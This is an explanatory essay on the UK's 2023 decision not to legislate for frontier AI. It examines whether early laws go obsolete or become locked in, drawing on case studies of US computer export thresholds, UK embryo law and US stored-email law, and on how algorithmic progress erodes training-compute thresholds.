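# Would an early frontier AI law have gone out of date? The lock-in and obsolescence argument in Britain

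## What did the British government claim in 2023 about rules going out of date?

In 2023 Britain had no statute written for the most advanced AI systems, and Rishi Sunak's Conservative government chose not to propose one. Ministers explained that they wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, thought existing regulators could deal with most uses of AI, and doubted that anyone understood the risks well enough to write good rules. They also argued that rules written so early would soon be out of date. If that last argument is sound, it also applies to early legislation for any other fast-moving technology.

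### Frontier AI and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 these were mostly large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and can draft a letter, write software or summarise a contract without being built for any one of those tasks. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) defines frontier AI as models that can do many different kinds of work and are at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". Because of the word "today's", a model that meets the definition one year may not meet it the next. A shifting definition is convenient for a summit but hard to use in a statute, because a company has to know whether the law covers it at any given time.

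Developers train a language model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

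Lawmakers like to use training compute because they can estimate it fairly well before anyone has tested the finished model. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), UK ministers called compute much easier to assess and govern than data or talent, and they raised the idea of a legal duty to report models above a certain size. Under such a rule, known as a compute threshold, a developer who trains a model with more than a set number of FLOP takes on duties that smaller developers do not have. Other governments have since written specific thresholds into law.

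### Acts and regulations

An Act of Parliament, or primary legislation, normally needs the agreement of both Houses, and normally only another Act can change it. Secondary legislation is law that ministers make, usually as regulations, under a power that an Act gives them. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains in *Secondary legislation* that ministers use it to fill in detail that an Act left open, update the law without a new Act, and respond to emergencies.

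The UK Parliament's *What is Secondary Legislation?* uses drugs law as an example of how rules can be updated. When governments learn that a new substance is dangerous, they often ban it by adding it to a list under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, so Parliament does not have to pass a new Act for each substance.

According to the UK Parliament's *Secondary legislation*, ministers can normally change an Act by regulation only if the Act itself allows it. Courts can also review regulations and occasionally quash them, which they cannot usually do to an Act. Some Acts let ministers amend or repeal primary legislation by regulation, and these "Henry VIII powers" are controversial. But secondary legislation makes up most of the country's general public law, according to the Hansard Society, a body that studies Parliament. For a frontier AI law in 2023, Parliament could in principle have put the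 main duties in an Act and left the numbers to regulations.

### From "rigid definitions" to "quick-fix" rules

The government first made its case in a white paper, a document in which British ministers set out policy before or instead of a bill. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented it to Parliament on 29 March 2023. Under its plan, existing regulators would apply five broad principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the means to contest a decision. The principles would have no legal force at first. The government argued that "new rigid and onerous legislative requirements" could hold back innovation and reduce its own ability to respond quickly to later advances.

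The white paper's plainest statement about obsolescence concerns the definition of AI. Ministers defined AI by its adaptivity, meaning that it learns patterns its programmers did not spell out, and its autonomy, meaning that it can make decisions without continuous human control. They preferred this to a list of technologies because "rigid definitions can quickly become outdated and restrictive". They also thought they could do without a rigid legal definition because they were making no blanket rules for particular technologies such as facial recognition or language models.

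That argument was about AI in general and supported a framework that had to cover shop chatbots as well as medical triage. For the most capable models, the UK government gave different reasons. It called specific rules for foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks, "premature" because they might stifle innovation, prevent people from adopting AI and distort the British AI industry. It did not say that such rules would go out of date, and the closest it came was a remark that compute could become a less useful measure if AI development became increasingly open-source.

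Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He gave two reasons. Britain had a presumption in favour of innovation, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". He also warned that only AI companies were testing their own models, said that governments should not rely on companies to assess themselves, and announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models from inside government. Sunak predicted that each new wave of AI would be more advanced than the last, and argued that shared understanding therefore had to keep pace. He did not warn that statutes would go out of date.

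On 6 February 2024, the UK government published its response to the consultation on the white paper, under the same title. In paragraph 76, it warned that introducing "binding measures too soon, even if highly targeted", could "fail to effectively address risks ...", and so keep people across the country from benefiting from AI. With the words "even if highly targeted", ministers extended the warning beyond a broad AI code to a narrow law for a handful of developers.

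The UK government's press release of the same day, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, put the claim more bluntly. It said ministers would not rush to legislate, or risk "'quick-fix' rules that would soon become outdated or ineffective". The response had said only that this "could quickly" happen. Calling the rules a "quick fix" also settles part of the argument in advance, since hardly anyone defends a quick fix. Whether a law was drafted carefully or hastily does not determine whether it goes out of date.

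The disagreement was about when to legislate. The UK government expected that every country would eventually need binding rules for the most capable systems. It sketched duties for the small number of companies above a threshold, which officials would set by combining training compute with tests of what a model can do. In the press release, Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the "firm recognition that new legislation will be needed" and urged the government to move quickly.

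In paragraph 76, the government also said it would consider a law if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, if it lacked confidence that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. It also wanted to have found targeted measures that would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition. None of these conditions is about the speed of the technology. That is odd if obsolescence was a serious reason for waiting, because a law passed in 2025 or 2026 would go out of date just as fast unless AI had slowed down. The government could reply that better-informed rules last longer. That may be true, but it is an argument about how well the government understands the technology rather than how fast the technology changes.

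### Ignorance, obsolescence and lock-in

Ministers tended not to separate the two arguments. In the press release, the UK government says that the risks of AI, and the best ways to reduce them, "are still not fully understood", and the next sentence is about outdated rules. A reader could easily think that the second statement follows from the first.

A law can go out of date even if legislators understood the technology perfectly when they wrote it. The white paper contains an example, though the UK government used it to make a point about gaps in regulation. British road safety law works by licensing human drivers. The people who designed that system knew what a car was and what a driver did, but the system no longer fitted once software could do the driving. Studying cars and drivers more closely at the outset would not have made licensing suit a vehicle without a driver. Legislators who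 misunderstand a technology can also pass a law that is wrong from its first day.

Ignorance and obsolescence also have different remedies. Research helps with ignorance, which is why the government set up the AI Safety Institute. It described its first challenge as "one of knowledge" and gave the Institute the job of finding out what the most powerful systems could do. But research does not stop the technology from changing, so the remedy for obsolescence is a quick and easy way to change the rule. The two problems are connected, because drafters who cannot say which feature of a model makes it dangerous are more likely to tie the law to a passing one. Still, evidence that ministers knew too little in 2023 does not by itself show that their rules would have gone out of date.

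Obsolescence is also different from lock-in. A rule is obsolete when it no longer fits the technology or the risk it was written for. It is locked in when it stays in place anyway because changing it is difficult or slow. The amendment lag is the time between a rule ceasing to fit and its correction. The Institute for Government uses welfare benefits as an example to explain secondary legislation. Inflation makes benefit rates out of date every year, but ministers uprate them each year by regulation, so there is plenty of obsolescence and very little lock-in.

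If a badly fitting rule does the same amount of harm each month, the total harm is that amount times the number of months before it is corrected. A threshold that stops fitting six months after each update, and that ministers correct within one month, is out of date about a seventh of the time. A rule that fits for ten years and then goes uncorrected for another ten is out of date half the time, although it aged far more slowly.

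The UK government made the lock-in claim in the executive summary of the response, where it wrote that acting before it understood the risks would leave it "unable to adapt quickly to emerging risks". It did not explain there what would stop it from adapting. In paragraph 76, it warned about measures that go out of date but did not say how long they would stay out of date.

### The argument in four premises

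The government never set the argument out step by step. A fair reconstruction from its documents runs like this:

Premise 1: A frontier AI law passed in 2023 would have had to fix definitions, thresholds and duties.

Premise 2: These would soon have stopped fitting the technology or its risks.

Premise 3: Parliament and ministers could not have corrected them quickly.

Premise 4: The resulting harm would have exceeded the harm of having no law.

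Conclusion: On this ground, Britain was right not to legislate for frontier AI in 2023.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and the second and third have to be true of the same parts of the law. Suppose an Act sets a compute threshold that goes out of date within a year, but a minister can reset it by regulation in a month. Suppose the Act also contains a duty to report serious accidents, which only Parliament can change but which would serve for decades. The second and third premises would each be true of part of the Act, but no part would end up both outdated and hard to change.

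The obvious argument for premise 1 is that a law has to tell companies whether it covers them and what they must do. The premise would be stronger with evidence that courts and businesses cannot work with looser language, or that countries which did legislate felt obliged to put numbers in the main text. It would be weaker if a 2023 Act could have stated its purpose and left the details to regulations. The UK government evidently thought something like this was possible, because it proposed "dynamic thresholds that can quickly respond to advances in AI development". In the same document it asked experts how obligations could be "flexible but clear", which suggests it had not yet worked out the drafting.

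Premise 2 depends heavily on the word "soon", and the government did not say how many years it meant. It also gave no example, in its passages on outdated definitions and measures, of a technology law that had aged this way. Better evidence exists now, because other governments wrote thresholds, definitions and duties around 2023, and anyone can check whether these still cover the intended models and risks. There were reasons to expect some rules to become outdated. Ministers thought that compute and capability tests together predicted a model's abilities reasonably well "at least for the time being", and they noted that some other technology might one day underpin the most capable systems. Other duties are general enough to survive a change of method, perhaps including risk management and openness about training data, both of which the UK government listed as possible obligations. It also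 matters which way an outdated rule errs, because a threshold that catches too many models wastes money, whereas one that misses dangerous models leaves the public exposed.

The government took both sides on premise 3. It wrote in the white paper that Britain's parliamentary system "reliably allows" targeted measures in response to new problems, including changes to existing law. This was meant to reassure readers that Parliament could fill a gap if one appeared. But if Parliament can fill a gap promptly, it can presumably update an outdated threshold promptly too. Elsewhere in the white paper, ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the five principles only "when parliamentary time allows", which acknowledges that such time is scarce. The record of older statutes should help test the premise. A string of technology laws that everyone knew were outdated and nobody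 repaired would support it. Prompt amendments, or ministers who routinely keep a law current by regulation, would count against it.

Premise 4 compares an outdated law with having no frontier AI law, but Britain still had some safeguards without one. Existing regulators could enforce the laws they already had, seven frontier companies published safety policies before the Bletchley summit at the government's request, and leading developers pledged to give the AI Safety Institute priority access to their systems. If those promises were enough, an outdated law would have added little, but the UK government was not sure that they were. It accepted that companies racing to release more capable systems might have incentives at odds with the public good. It also accepted that, by relying on existing regulators, it might miss significant risks and leave the developers of the most capable systems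 unaccountable.

Someone defending premise 4 would therefore look for evidence that outdated rules did real damage, such as deterring companies, tying up safety staff in pointless paperwork, or creating a false sense of security that delayed something better. An opponent would look for imperfect laws that still made developers run tests or disclose information they would otherwise have kept private.

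## Why are outdated technology laws often left in place?

The British case for waiting depends partly on how long an outdated rule stays in force. Scholars wrote about this long before anyone proposed a frontier AI law. Three of the most useful are David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, and two law professors, Gary Marchant of Arizona State University and Lyria Bennett Moses of the University of New South Wales. They did not all describe the same problem, and Collingridge's work supports waiting less than it appears to in a quick summary.

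### Collingridge's dilemma of control

Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that while a technology is new, a government could change its course fairly easily but does not know enough about the likely harm to justify stepping in. By the time the harm is obvious, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

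In this account, the technology rather than the law becomes hard to change. Collingridge called this process entrenchment. Businesses, habits and other technologies come to depend on the new technology until nobody can change it without disturbing all of them. For example, by the time the congestion and fumes from cars were plain to everyone, millions of people lived in suburbs that they could not leave without driving.

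The dilemma is therefore an argument against delay as well as for it. Sunak asked how anyone could write laws for something not yet fully understood. His question describes the early stage well enough, but it doesn't cover the drawbacks of waiting until the technology is understood.

Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions they could reverse cheaply, which he called corrigible, instead of waiting. Genus and Stirling explain that he favoured options with low fixed costs when the cost of correction was unknown, and technologies in which people could find and fix mistakes quickly. He studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Each had long lead times, large units, high capital costs or a need for specialised infrastructure, which made errors expensive to undo.

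Collingridge was writing about machines and buildings, but his advice applies reasonably well to statutes. A long Act that takes two years to pass and bases every duty on one definition is hard to change, somewhat like a nuclear power station. A short Act with an adjustable number in it is easier to change, more like a row of small generators. Read this way, Collingridge supports a law that is easy to amend and gives no particular reason to prefer no law.

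Genus and Stirling, however, criticise Collingridge for paying too little attention to how institutions organise decisions about technology. This omission is especially important for statutes, because how easily a rule can be changed depends largely on whether it is in an Act or a regulation.

### Marchant's pacing problem

In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Marchant defines the pacing problem as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He thinks much existing law assumes a static world, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed while technology has sped up.

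Andrew Askland's introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) compares many regulations to a snapshot of something moving away from the camera. He has in mind privacy rules written for particular information technologies. Companies soon replace those technologies with others that the rules' wording does not cover.

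The US Clean Air Act contains a particularly avoidable case. In 1990 Congress wrote a scale of increasingly strict requirements for areas with too much ozone in the air. It tied the scale to the standard then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour, even though the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the limit and the averaging period, so the scale no longer matched the standard, and years of litigation followed.

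The pacing problem is harder to demonstrate in general. People who write about it often cite the growth in computing power, patents or DNA data. Those figures show that technology changes quickly, but not that any particular law has stopped working. The law against theft, for example, still applies to computers even though they have become faster.

### Why "technology" is a poor target

Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, complains that people who say the law cannot keep up seldom define what keeping up would mean. Most inventions need no legal response. For example, killing someone with a newly designed device is murder under existing law.

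Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the real legal difficulties that new technology causes into four kinds. A technology may need a law of its own, as railways did. It may leave people unsure how an old rule applies. In 1955, for example, an English court had to decide whether accepting a contract by telex was more like telephoning or posting a letter, and it chose telephoning. An old rule may also cover too much or too little. American courts once admitted business records as evidence only if they were originals or first permanent copies, which made little sense for a computer file that a company updated every day.

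Bennett Moses uses the word "obsolescence" only for the remaining kind, where a rule has lost its point. The ordinary meaning is broader and would include a rule whose scope has become wrong. A rule may lose its point because the conduct it governs has disappeared, the facts that justified it have changed, or enforcing it has become too expensive. For example, California law from 1872 conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Parties to paternity suits used blood tests as evidence from the 1930s, but the state did not let the tests rebut the presumption until 1980.

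The subtitle of Bennett Moses's 2013 article *How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology* refers to problems with "technology" as a regulatory target. The objection is that the reasons for regulating, such as injury, fraud or loss of privacy, seldom belong to a single technology. Legislators who write a law about one device will have to rewrite it when people do the same harm with another. A compute threshold for AI is open to this objection because it targets the technology. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) applies the same thinking to AI, and recommends that policymakers look at how, when and why AI applications change society as well as at the applications themselves.

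A law that simply names the harm to be prevented can be too vague to follow, as Bennett Moses shows with the example of car brakes. Requiring anti-lock brakes favours one design, so legislators could set a maximum stopping distance instead. That would treat all existing brakes fairly, but it might still ban a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Ordering everyone to act so as to preserve human life would avoid that problem, but manufacturers would not know what to do differently. Careful drafting can delay the mismatch between law and technology but cannot rule it out, so Bennett Moses ends up relying on institutions. Agencies with technical experts can usually update detailed rules faster than a legislature can, and courts can interpret old wording in light of its purpose.

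### How a rule gets stuck

The most familiar obstacle to updating a law is a lack of parliamentary time. The King's Speech of November 2023 listed 21 bills for the government's entire programme for the coming session. A bill to correct one definition in a technology statute would have had to displace another bill or become part of a larger one. Legislators tend to return to a subject after a scandal or a disaster, and an outdated definition may cause neither. But the shortage of time is a matter of priorities, since Parliament can pass a short bill in days when ministers want it badly enough.

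Firms that have paid to comply with a bad rule may prefer it to a better one because of the price of switching, not because of what they have already spent. Suppose a company spends £1 million a year on tests that an old rule requires. A better rule would cut that to £600,000, but the company would have to spend £4 million rebuilding its systems and would need ten years to recover the money. If it expects the rule to change again in five years, it will defend the old rule, even though it would rather have had the new one from the start.

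Some groups also benefit from a rule and will lobby to keep it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over its regulators, among the hidden costs of legislating early, and concludes that the law should not chase technology. The European Union's database right illustrates the danger, although it was more a disappointing law than an outdated one. The EU created this property right in 1996 to encourage companies to produce databases. When the European Commission reviewed it in 2005, it found no proof that the right had done so, but publishers insisted that they needed it, and the EU kept it. However, capture can damage a law at any age, and industries also lobby to weaken rules that still suit the technology, so the risk of capture is as much a reason to watch who asks for an amendment as a reason to avoid early laws.

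Court rulings can make a rule harder to change than lawmakers intended. In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists then thought that such substances were rare, but later tests suggested that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt additives that carried trivial risks, but federal courts held that the wording did not allow this and that only Congress could change it. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause but left it in place for other additives.

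A rule may also become harder to change because other countries have copied it. Companies can then design one product or procedure for all the countries that share the rule. If one country later corrects its version, it creates a second standard, and exporters will object. This mechanism is plausible, but there is less evidence for it here than for the others, and countries can also copy each other's corrections.

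All of these forces can also delay a first law, so it is hard to say in general whether they are a reason to act or to wait. Three older statutes show what happened when a rule no longer fitted the technology.

### Powerful computers: a number with two speeds

During the 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers that foreign governments might use to design weapons. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from its hardware. Like a compute threshold for AI, this was a single number that they could work out in advance, but it measured a machine's speed rather than the total computation used in training.

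The threshold for a supercomputer quickly went out of date. It was 195 MTOPS in the early 1990s, and officials raised it to 1,500 in 1994. In January 1996 the Clinton administration brought in new rules that sorted countries into four tiers. One tier had about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence to sell a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in those countries, or above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian one. The administration made these changes by regulation, so Congress did not have to pass a law.

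Congress intervened after American computers were found in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which became law in November 1997, required companies to notify the government before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries, even to a civilian buyer. If an agency objected within ten days, the company needed a licence. The President could raise this threshold only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days.

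From then on, the government raised two closely related thresholds at different speeds. On 1 July 1999, President Clinton announced that the licence level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers and 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers. The Commerce Department put both increases into force about a month later, but the notification level stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until January 2000. In the meantime, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Its advertising showed tanks and said that the government classed the computer as a weapon.

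| Increase announced | New level for military buyers (MTOPS) | Notification level caught up |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

Although six months is short for legislation, the delay kept the notification rule constantly behind. By the time each of the first three increases applied to it, the President had already announced the next or was about to. Congress responded in October 2000, almost three years after it created the delay, by cutting the waiting period to 60 days, which is why the last two rows have shorter gaps.

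Adjustable thresholds partly succeeded here, since the 2,000 MTOPS threshold did not stay in place for a decade. But the notification level rose 95-fold between January 2000 and March 2002, far faster than computer chips improved. Officials were catching up with machines already on sale, but they were also choosing to control much less. A threshold that ministers can easily raise may look up to date even as the policy behind it covers less.

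The unit of measurement also lasted longer than the number. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported that the system was ineffective because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers together to match the performance of a controlled one. Raising the number could not solve that. The United States kept the unit, MTOPS, until April 2006, when it adopted a new formula. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed on that formula the previous December. International coordination does seem to have affected the timing here, although the group also supplied the replacement.

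### Cloned embryos: a definition that courts rescued

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set up a regulator to license fertility treatment and embryo research. The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". The definition caused no difficulty in 1990, because every human embryo then came from a fertilised egg.

The drafters had thought about cloning, and the Act banned the method they had in mind, which was replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo. But the scientists who announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997 had put the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, and nothing was fertilised. If someone had done the same with human cells, the result would arguably have fallen outside both the ban and the Act's definition of an embryo. In that case, the regulator would have had no power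 to license or stop the work.

Ministers believed that the Act already covered cloned embryos. Two official advisory bodies suggested in December 1998 that the government consider an explicit ban on cloning babies, but it had not passed one by the time Bruno Quintavalle went to court on behalf of the ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion party. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed with him that the Act did not apply to embryos made by the new method.

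The ruling appeared to leave Britain open to Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who was publicly promising to clone a human being. Parliament responded with the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001, which received royal assent on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. The Act made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation, with a maximum sentence of ten years. It did not change the definition in the 1990 Act, so for the moment research on cloned embryos needed no licence.

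The Court of Appeal closed that gap in January 2002 by reversing the High Court's decision, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the reversal in March 2003. The judges held that Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos created outside the body, and that the words about fertilisation dealt with when an embryo began to count as one, not how it was made. Lord Bingham illustrated the limits of this approach by saying that a court could not apply an old Act about dogs to cats, but could apply it to a creature that people had only later come to regard as a dog.

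Bennett Moses recommends this kind of purposive reading. It worked here because the 1990 Act had a clear purpose and a cloned embryo was very similar to the embryos Parliament had in mind. It also depended on someone suing. Bennett Moses points out that courts must decide the cases that come before them, while a legislature can always do nothing, but courts cannot go looking for outdated definitions.

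Parliament rewrote the definition of an embryo through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008. The new definition drops the reference to completed fertilisation and includes an egg undergoing any process capable of producing an embryo. Ministers brought the main changes into force in October 2009, more than twelve years after the announcement about Dolly.

The length of the amendment lag depends on which repair one counts. Parliament banned cloned babies less than five years after Dolly and less than three weeks after the High Court ruling. The courts restored the regulator's authority over research about two months after that ruling had denied it. Amending the text itself took over a decade, but by then the delay was fairly harmless because judges had settled what the text meant.

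### Stored email: agreement without a repair

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 regulates when police can obtain email from the company that stores it. For messages stored for 180 days or less, police need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For older messages, the Act allowed them to use a subpoena or a court order that was easier to obtain.

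This distinction was reasonable in 1986, when storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their messages to their own computers. An email left on a company's machine for six months looked abandoned. Storage then became cheaper, and in 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free space and encouraged users to keep everything. As a result, the 180-day rule gave the weakest protection to years of private correspondence. Bennett Moses describes this kind of change in the facts behind a rule as one of the ways laws become obsolete.

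In December 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email, whatever its age. The decision bound only courts in four states, but large email companies began to insist on warrants across the country. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that there was no principled basis for treating messages more than 180 days old differently from newer ones.

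By that point hardly anyone defended the distinction, but Congress still did not remove it. The House of Representatives passed the Email Privacy Act by 419 votes to 0 in April 2016. In the Senate, the bill's sponsors withdrew it from a committee after other senators tried to attach wider surveillance powers. The House passed it again in February 2017, but the Senate again did not pass it. The 180-day rule was still in the statute in 2025, 39 years after Congress wrote it.

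The law stayed in place partly because some agencies stood to lose from changing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces financial law, can issue subpoenas but cannot obtain criminal warrants. It objected that requiring a warrant for all email would leave it unable to get messages from the companies that store them. This specific objection from a small group had more effect than the mild preference of a very large majority. The court ruling probably contributed too, in the opposite way to the Delaney Clause. Once companies were demanding warrants, the outdated text did less damage, and users had less reason to press the Senate.

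Congress could amend this statute when it wanted to. Microsoft had refused to hand over email that it stored in Ireland, and the dispute had reached the Supreme Court. Both the Justice Department and the large technology companies wanted new rules for data held abroad. The CLOUD Act was introduced on 6 February 2018 and became law 45 days later, on 23 March, as part of a spending bill. It amended the same part of the 1986 Act that contains the 180-day rule.

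### Quick repairs and slow ones

Outdated rules were much easier to update when somebody outside the legislature could change them. The Commerce Department could change a licence level in about a month, while a change to a similar number in a statute had to wait half a year. British judges could extend an old definition without asking Parliament. American police and email companies could change their practices, but they could not repeal the 180-day rule.

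Officials can raise a threshold from 2,000 to 6,500 without rethinking anything. They found it much harder to accept that the speed of a single machine was no longer the right thing to measure, and having the power to change the number did not help them see this sooner. An adjustable threshold lets officials correct a wrong value, but it may also hide the fact that they are measuring the wrong thing, because each increase looks like routine maintenance.

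When only a legislature could act, speed depended less on how outdated the law was than on who wanted it changed and how urgently. The prospect of human cloning was frightening, a court judgment had established when the existing law failed, and the ban faced hardly any organised opposition. It was also very short. The email bill had unanimous support in the House, but there was no comparable emergency, and it had to get through a committee in which a few senators wanted something in return. The CLOUD Act suggests that the complexity of the statute was not the main obstacle.

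The email case may not apply to Britain, where a government with a Commons majority controls most of the parliamentary timetable and the House of Lords cannot block its bills indefinitely. Ministers could probably correct a frontier AI law faster than Congress could. The embryology case is a better guide to the British risk, which is that ministers leave an outdated law in place, because they believe the old wording will do or have other priorities, until a court or a scandal forces them to act.

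Three chosen cases cannot show how often outdated laws get stuck. Lawyers remember these statutes because something dramatic happened to them. Regulations that officials update routinely get little attention, and an outdated rule that nobody enforces can go unnoticed for years. A proper estimate would need a list of technology laws chosen without regard to how they turned out, with the dates when each stopped fitting the technology and when someone fixed it. Even the first date can be disputed. Read literally, the embryo definition stopped fitting in 1997, but under the House of Lords' reasoning it never really did.

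## Would a computing threshold set in 2023 still pick out the right models?

In the 1990s American export officials knew to raise their computing threshold because computers were getting faster. A threshold for training compute is harder to keep current, because some changes in AI are reasons to lower it and others are reasons to raise it. Since late 2024 developers have also relied more on a way of improving models that may add little to training compute.

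### Why lawmakers chose training compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government when they planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and to report how they protected it from theft and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, although the European Commission can change that figure. Developers of models above the threshold have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Britain has no statutory compute threshold. If ministers had set one in 2023, they would probably have chosen a figure close to one of these two.

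Training compute is available before a model is finished, and it is easy to check. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a company that rents out the chips can verify the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also tracks cost. The paper estimates that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in rented computing and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold does not cover students and small firms.

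The link between compute and danger is looser. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text, following fairly regular curves known as scaling laws. A model with smaller errors can usually do more, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Each of these steps has exceptions, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only "a very crude proxy for risk".

The six in the rule of thumb for training compute (6 × parameters × training tokens) is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are used when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the estimate of Epoch AI,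 a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models. This is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under the American threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the American threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

Developers can also calculate the total number of operations from the hardware. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip in 2023, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week at full speed. Developers multiply that weekly figure by the number of chips and weeks, then reduce the result to allow for time when the chips run below full speed.

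Outsiders often have neither set of figures. Epoch AI then infers compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It could not confidently place 22 models above or below 10²⁵. But the developers, who have to obey the rule, know how much compute they used.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score had halved about every 8 months.

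If that rate continued, the compute needed to train a given model would have halved 4.75 times in the 38 months between October 2023 and December 2026, falling by a factor of about 27 (2^4.75). A model that would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP when Biden signed the order would now take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the American and EU thresholds.

Ho and colleagues gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months for the halving time. A 5-month halving time gives 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and a 14-month one gives 1.5 × 10²⁵. Their data stopped in 2023 and covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They left out post-training, which later turns the model into a useful assistant.

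Most newer estimates that include some post-training give faster rates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* has a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, looked at models released between 2023 and 2025. It tracked the least compute any developer had needed to reach each level of ability. That amount fell sixteenfold a year at the median, and about sixtyfold a year on a weighted average.

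*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new training methods directly in experiments. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply a 2.23-fold gain a year for models trained with around 10²³ FLOP, which is at the slow end of the estimates.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | December 2026 equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.23-fold | 8 × 10²⁴ |
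| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 7 × 10²² |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.5 × 10²² |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 × 10²⁰ |

The last row is hard to believe. It implies that a single A100 running for about nine days could train a model as good as one that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023. The sixtyfold rate comes from short periods, some of only a few months, and the rates for different levels of ability ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A critic replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. The author agreed that nobody should trust the particular number, and gave an overall estimate of twentyfold a year, with a range from 2 to 200.

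Some evidence also supports the slower rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the pre-training figure with the fall in the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, that price fell 3.2-fold a year, close to the rate Ho and colleagues found.

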